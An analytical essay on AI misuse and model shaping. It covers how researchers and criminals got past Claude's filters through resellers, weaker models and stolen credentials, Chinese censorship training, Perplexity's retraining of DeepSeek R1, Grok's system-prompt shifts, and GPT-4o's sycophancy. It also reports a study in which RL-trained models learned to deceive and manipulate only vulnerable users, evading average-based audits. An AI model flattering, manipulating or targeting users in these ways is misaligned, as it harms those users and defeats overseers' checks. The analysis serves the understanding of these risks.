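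Screening for dangerous knowledge would not have caught this misuse, because the evidence was a pattern across thousands of accounts and conversations. A hosting company can look for such a pattern, but in this case it had to search more than two million messages.

### Five biology cases

The same report includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no AI company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

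The investigation into the first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed work, which would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that might serve vaccine research or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. It banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude also gave editorial help with later write-ups of the chikungunya research.

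In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning work on bird flu and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such requests, so the whole exchange took place on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical.

The filters did much less in the other three cases. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, for a customer of the reseller with more than a dozen clients. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and no filter intervened. Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins with little interference from the filters. Anthropic says this was by design, because its filter was meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were experts looking for new compounds that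 might become medicines.

Anthropic blocked some requests and closed accounts, but Claude had already helped in several cases, so the New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* gives the safeguards too much credit. It is also too harsh on the scientists. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples". Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked research groups routinely get around its controls, not that a threat is imminent. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

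Anthropic also concludes that filters are not enough in technical biology without vetted access and record-keeping. This conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, which already runs a vetting programme, but the cases support it. The filter worked best when the subject of a request was enough to raise suspicion.

### Why hosted models fill the record

The number of published cases depends on more than the amount of misuse:

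published cases = actual cases × share that someone detects × share of those that someone publishes

The greater number of misuse reports about Claude and ChatGPT than about open-weight models doesn't show that people misuse Claude and ChatGPT more, because equal amounts of misuse can produce different numbers of reports. Suppose people misuse hosted and open-weight models 1,000 times each. If a hosting company detects 10% of its cases and publishes a tenth of those, the public learns of ten. If outsiders detect 1% of the cases on private machines and publish a tenth of those, the public learns of one. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

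Some kinds of misuse are also easier to trace to a model than others. A fake nude or an abuse image can reach the victim, a website or an analyst, who may be able to tell that a model made it. A fraudulent email may contain nothing that identifies the model that wrote it. This is probably why most well-documented cases of open-weight misuse involve images. There is far less evidence of how people have used the thousands of text models with their refusals removed.

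Several people described in Anthropic's report also used systems that Anthropic couldn't see. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and after a test firing apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned its accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that didn't need Claude. A Chinese researcher developing software for jamming radar ran a private model alongside Claude. Anthropic would have no record if either continued working after the ban.

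Even when a company hosts its own model, it can't see everything people do with it. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service that doesn't retain customers' conversations. Anthropic also chooses what to publish, and says it selected the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Such reports make a company look vigilant, and in this one Anthropic also accuses Chinese competitors of misconduct. This doesn't make the cases false, but outsiders can't check most of them.

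However, the scientists and criminals in Anthropic's report used fake identities, resellers and stolen credentials to reach Claude, even though they could have downloaded a capable model for free. This suggests that they found hosted models worth the extra trouble. That may change as open-weight models catch up, and company reports could then become shorter while misuse grows.

### How many cases needed training

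Very few of these people changed a model's weights. The table groups the five biology cases because they come from one investigation team and raise the same question.

| Case | Model | Did the misuser retrain it? | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Open-weight | Yes | Hosting site restricted downloads, too late |
| WormGPT, 2023 | Open-weight | Yes, according to the seller | None applied |
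| Two later WormGPTs, 2025 | One hosted, one open-weight | Not the hosted one, possibly the other | Refusals gave way to hidden instructions |
| Child abuse image models | Open-weight | Yes | None applied on private machines |
| Fake nudes of politicians and celebrities | Open-weight | Yes | Hosting site removed some tools after press reports |
| Image editors on Hugging Face | Run through a website | No | Almost none in place |
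| Sexualised images from Grok | Hosted | No | Failed until xAI restricted the feature |
| Windows malware | Hosted | No | OpenAI closed the accounts |
| ShinyHunters extortion | Hosted | No | Anthropic disrupted the activity after thefts had taken place |
| Dating apps | Hosted | No | Claude complied, and Anthropic later closed the accounts |
| Rocket guidance | Hosted | No | Filters blocked many requests, then Anthropic closed the accounts |
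| Biology research | Hosted | No | Filters blocked some requests, and one banned operator returned |

Of the twelve cases, three definitely involved fine-tuning and two may have. In the other seven, people misused a model without modifying it. None shows any sign of reinforcement learning, which is unsurprising, since it takes more skill and computing power than most of these people needed.

The three definite cases also differ considerably from the laboratory experiments. Kilcher's model had no refusals to remove, and the image models mainly learned to depict a particular person. Fine-tuning added material that the users already had. Data filtering is a poor defence against this because it can't stop users from supplying their own material later.

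Other cases in Anthropic's report did involve training, but of other models. Seven Chinese AI companies collected Claude's answers to train their own systems, and a Russian freelance group trained a separate image classifier for attack drones while Claude helped with the software. Neither case involved sending Anthropic a file of training examples. Better screening in a fine-tuning service would not have stopped any of the hosted cases in the table, but monitoring accounts and conversations exposed most of them, often after the model had already helped.

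## Companies and governments that train models toward other ends

Anthropic exposed most of the hosted misuse in its September report because it was looking for such misuse. But a company has no reason to use its screening and monitoring against a change its own managers ordered, and a government with power over the company can also order such a change.

Some of these changes are deliberate, and the owner gets roughly what it wanted. Others are careless, and the owner rewards one behavior but gets another, as OpenAI did when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter people. Users may not be able to tell which kind they are seeing, but the remedies differ. A careless company will usually fix a fault once it notices. If a company meant to slant its model, somebody has to make it stop, or users have to switch to another model.

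### What China requires of a chatbot

China's rules are unusually explicit. Since August 2023, they have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) describe a system of delegated censorship, in which companies do the censoring and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, audits them and can fine them or shut them down. Before launching a public service, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had done so, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

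Developers in China reportedly have to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model gives safe answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline to answer. About half of the questions it must decline concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes these figures from a 2024 Wall Street Journal article, which got them from unnamed people.

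The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets much lower minimums. It calls for at least 2,000 test questions, at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer. Assessors sample at least 300 from each of the last two sets. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. These figures and the higher ones may both be right, since the standard gives only minimums.

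The questions that a model must answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. A developer therefore can't pass by training a model to refuse whenever someone mentions China. But at least 90% of the model's sampled answers to the general test questions must also be free of all 31 listed risks, including harming the national image, so the safest answer to a question about Chinese history is probably the official one.

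The standard also tells developers to use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to correct problems they find while running a service. Before training, they must filter their data and reject any source in which more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the document.

The standard lists subversion under "socialist core values", alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. A developer can teach a model to refuse all four in one training run. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) accepts that the rules include real protections for users but concludes that the rules put the regime's political security first.

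Safeguards around the model serve the same purpose. According to the article that Language Log quotes, services must cut off anyone who asks improper questions three times in a row or five times in a day. A censor decides what counts as misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same method when they close accounts over what people ask.

It is less clear how strictly the regulator applies all this. The standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the regulator can enforce the tougher parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so often. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials fear too much regulation will leave China behind. Even so, authorities took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months.

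### How DeepSeek's models censor

To measure the results, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek's R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could check whether a subject appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

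*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not flag as unsafe. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, counted how many Communist Party talking points a model agreed with and published scores for several Chinese models in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result for DeepSeek |
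|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Refusals of political questions in Chinese | About 36%, against 0% to 2.8% for models from outside China |
| Qiu and colleagues | Topics that got no answer | 1.9% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Topics whose key words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer | 11.1% |
| Naseh and colleagues | Censored prompts that got a stock pro-government statement instead of a refusal | 97.3% |
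| NIST | Party talking points that the model agreed with in Chinese | About 26% |

The last of these results is for R1-0528, a later version of R1.

Averaging these percentages would not give an overall rate of censorship. Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 had censored, so their 97.3% describes the form the censorship took, not how common it was. Qiu and colleagues' measure is crude because an answer can discuss a topic without using its key words. But they found neither kind of censorship on any of their 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage.

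Some of the censorship happens outside the model. DeepSeek's servers blocked four of Qiu and colleagues' prompts with an error message before R1 could answer. The rest seems to be in the weights, because Naseh and colleagues found that R1 still censored its answers when people ran it privately. When censoring, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a refusal or an official-sounding statement. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

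A count of refusals misses false answers, which may do more harm. Pan and Xu judged about 22% of DeepSeek's responses completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Someone who asked in order to learn who Liu was may not notice the error.

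Pan and Xu caution that they haven't shown that regulation caused any of this. Models trained mostly on Chinese text might reflect what is missing from a censored internet without anyone intending it. To check this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English, and the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and other models. The difference between models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predated the 2023 rules, refused just 10% of the questions, while the later ones refused between 32% and 60%. That is consistent with the rules having caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins. Given this evidence and the written requirements, deliberate training looks like the best explanation for most of the difference.

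CAISI, a US government body within NIST, reported similar findings. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI has its own interest in the comparison, however, and the same announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates".

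### Retraining R1 to answer

DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so others could change them. In 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity retrained the model to answer questions that DeepSeek had trained it to avoid, and called the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence. Perplexity said it couldn't use R1's reasoning abilities without "first mitigating its bias and censorship", eWeek reported. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, retrained the model on some 40,000 prompts, and published the new weights under an open licence.

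The company then tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. People and other models judged whether it evaded the questions. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model answered without censorship and did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, independently tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version. It showed little censorship at full precision. But when they compressed it by storing each weight with fewer digits, as people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware, it again refused some questions in line with the party's positions. This is probably because the retraining had suppressed the old behaviour without removing it, much as refusal training suppresses dangerous knowledge. People who download a compressed copy may therefore get a more censored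 model than the one Perplexity tested.

Rager and colleagues also found that Perplexity's model still refused requests in categories such as human trafficking, harassment and fraud. So in this case, the company removed political refusals but left many ordinary safety refusals in place.

R1 1776 is fully an opposite use, since Perplexity raised the likelihood of answers that DeepSeek had made less likely, and it gave people more access to information. A working tamper-resistant safeguard in DeepSeek's model would have prevented this. A hosting site that banned every model with its refusals removed would have had to ban R1 1776 too. Any rule that allows R1 1776 but bans a model for writing ransomware requires a judgement, political as much as technical, about what the refusals were protecting.

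Perplexity also chose which answers counted as unbiased. Its choices are easier to defend than DeepSeek's, because they concern events that historians have documented well, but a user of R1 1776 still relies on a company's judgement.

### Grok's hidden instructions

In 2025, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot, Grok, on subjects such as left-wing violence, birth rates and non-binary genders. Grok's tone soon shifted. It also promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann treat the changes as an owner using a model to push his politics.

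But the cited press reports attribute the shifts mainly to Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. They don't show that anyone retrained the model. These instructions stop affecting the model when the company removes them. Grok is therefore good evidence that an owner can redirect a popular model, but it doesn't help much in judging fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

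The Grok case also shows how a deliberate change can have unintended results. One update told Grok to be more "politically incorrect". The model then praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust's death toll, which presumably went further than its owner intended. An instruction of a few words doesn't specify what other behavior should follow from it. Experiments with insecure code found a similar problem with narrow fine-tuning.

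### User approval as a reward

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 made the model agree too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the model to flatter people, and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it.

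OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and said the model's memory of past conversations may also have contributed.

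A small example shows how this can happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user approval gives them 5 and 9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the scores are:

honest: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7

flattering: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.3

In an invented example, training switches from favouring honesty to favouring flattery once approval counts for more than a third of the score. At 40%, the honest answer gets 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2. OpenAI hasn't published its own numbers. But a developer who raises the weight gradually could see nothing wrong until it passes such a point, and several changes that look harmless separately can together push it past that point.

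OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the model's flattery. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released it, which it later called the wrong decision. Asking users whether they liked the model was unlikely to expose the flattery, because rewarding the model for being liked had probably helped cause it.

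By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. Hosting the model let OpenAI reverse the update quickly, but a company that valued the extra approval from users could have left it in place.

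Williams and Carroll (2024) had described a worse version of the same problem five months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings meant to resemble ordinary use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned approval. In one experiment, where only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and target those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

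This makes manipulation hard to find with a test based on averages, because a model could treat 98% of people well and seriously harm the rest. If an auditor tests a model with 50 users picked at random from such a population, the chance that none of them is vulnerable is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The auditor would need about 150 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and would still have to notice what the model did to that person. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the update. Two percent of that is 10 million people, but the 2% was a setting in an experiment, and nobody has measured the real share.

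The experiment used simulated users, so it shows what this kind of reward can teach a model, but not how often this happens in commercial products. GPT-4o's flattery is a milder case. OpenAI's account describes no targeting of vulnerable users, though a company's ordinary tests could easily miss such targeting.

### Disclosure and outside auditors

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose their training methods and data to the authorities. An official with those records could find a set of political questions that a model was trained to refuse, or see that a company had started to reward thumbs-up clicks. The refusal data would be easier to judge because its purpose is plain from reading it. OpenAI knew the details of its new reward and still didn't foresee that the model would flatter users, so a regulator reading a description of the reward would probably have missed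 it too.

Training records also wouldn't show an instruction that a company added to its system prompt after training. Ball and Hackemann suggest extending the disclosure duties, but they note that nobody has worked out what to do about a developer beyond the law's effective reach, or a state that is itself the problem. China already makes developers report to an authority, but that same authority wants the refusals.

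Ball and Hackemann also want developers to open their training policies, methods and data at least to independent auditors. An auditor with enough access could do more than a regulator reading a file, such as examining reward settings, hidden instructions and records of who changed them, and asking staff which warnings they had raised before a release. It might find evidence like the unease of GPT-4o's testers. But the auditor would need the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it, and a company that slanted its model on purpose has little reason to cooperate.

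Ball and Hackemann report that the Trump administration rejected legislation like the European Union's and repealed existing US rules. They also report that it has pressed technology companies to change their models to suit its agenda, for example by removing instructions about diversity and inclusion. A company that gave in to such pressure is unlikely to ask an auditor it hired to investigate the resulting changes.

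### Independent tests

Outside researchers can test a model without its owner's help, so testing is the only one of these checks that has produced much evidence about DeepSeek. But a test with a fixed list of questions finds only what its designers thought to ask about. Rager and colleagues therefore built an automated search that uses each subject a model refuses to discuss to look for related ones. They tried it on Tülu 3 8B, whose developers had published what they trained it to refuse. The search found about 83% of the known subjects, compared with 77% when the researchers asked the model for a list. On DeepSeek's R1, the search found the politically sensitive subjects, which asking for a list did not reveal.

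How censored a model appears also depends on the language it is tested in. According to NIST, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Someone who tested it only in English could easily conclude that it was barely censored.

Researchers can also mistake ordinary safety refusals for censorship. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China and found that one of OpenAI's models refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, so a refusal was weak evidence of political censorship. They therefore compared R1 with other models before counting a response as political censorship.

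Even a good test can't show whether a developer intended a model's bias. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, leaned further towards Beijing's positions when researchers questioned them in Chinese. This is probably because much of the Chinese text available for training comes from a state-controlled media system. China's government can influence these models without giving their developers orders, and the developers may not know that it has.

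A test also cannot make anyone change a model. Published results might embarrass a company that sells to the public in many countries, but a company whose government requires the censorship can treat them as proof of compliance.

### Competition

For people who can choose, switching to another model may be the most practical remedy. Someone who dislikes Grok's politics can use a different chatbot, and R1 1776 gave people DeepSeek's reasoning with less of its censorship. Comparing two models' answers can also reveal an omission that is hard to notice in a single fluent answer.

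This helps less when users don't know which model they are using. Pan and Xu point out that companies outside China may build products on Chinese models and pass on the censorship without realising it. They asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall and got a refusal, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A tourist who got the same refusal from a travel app might think the app was broken.

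Competition can also make flattery worse. Testers liked OpenAI's update before its release, so a company that refuses to flatter may lose customers to one that does. Rival models may also share a fault, as GPT-4o and Claude Opus did in Chinese.

People in China have the most to gain from an uncensored alternative, but they have little access to one. Semafor notes that China blocks Western chatbots. According to Ball and Hackemann, since 2023 it has also blocked Hugging Face, where Perplexity published R1 1776.
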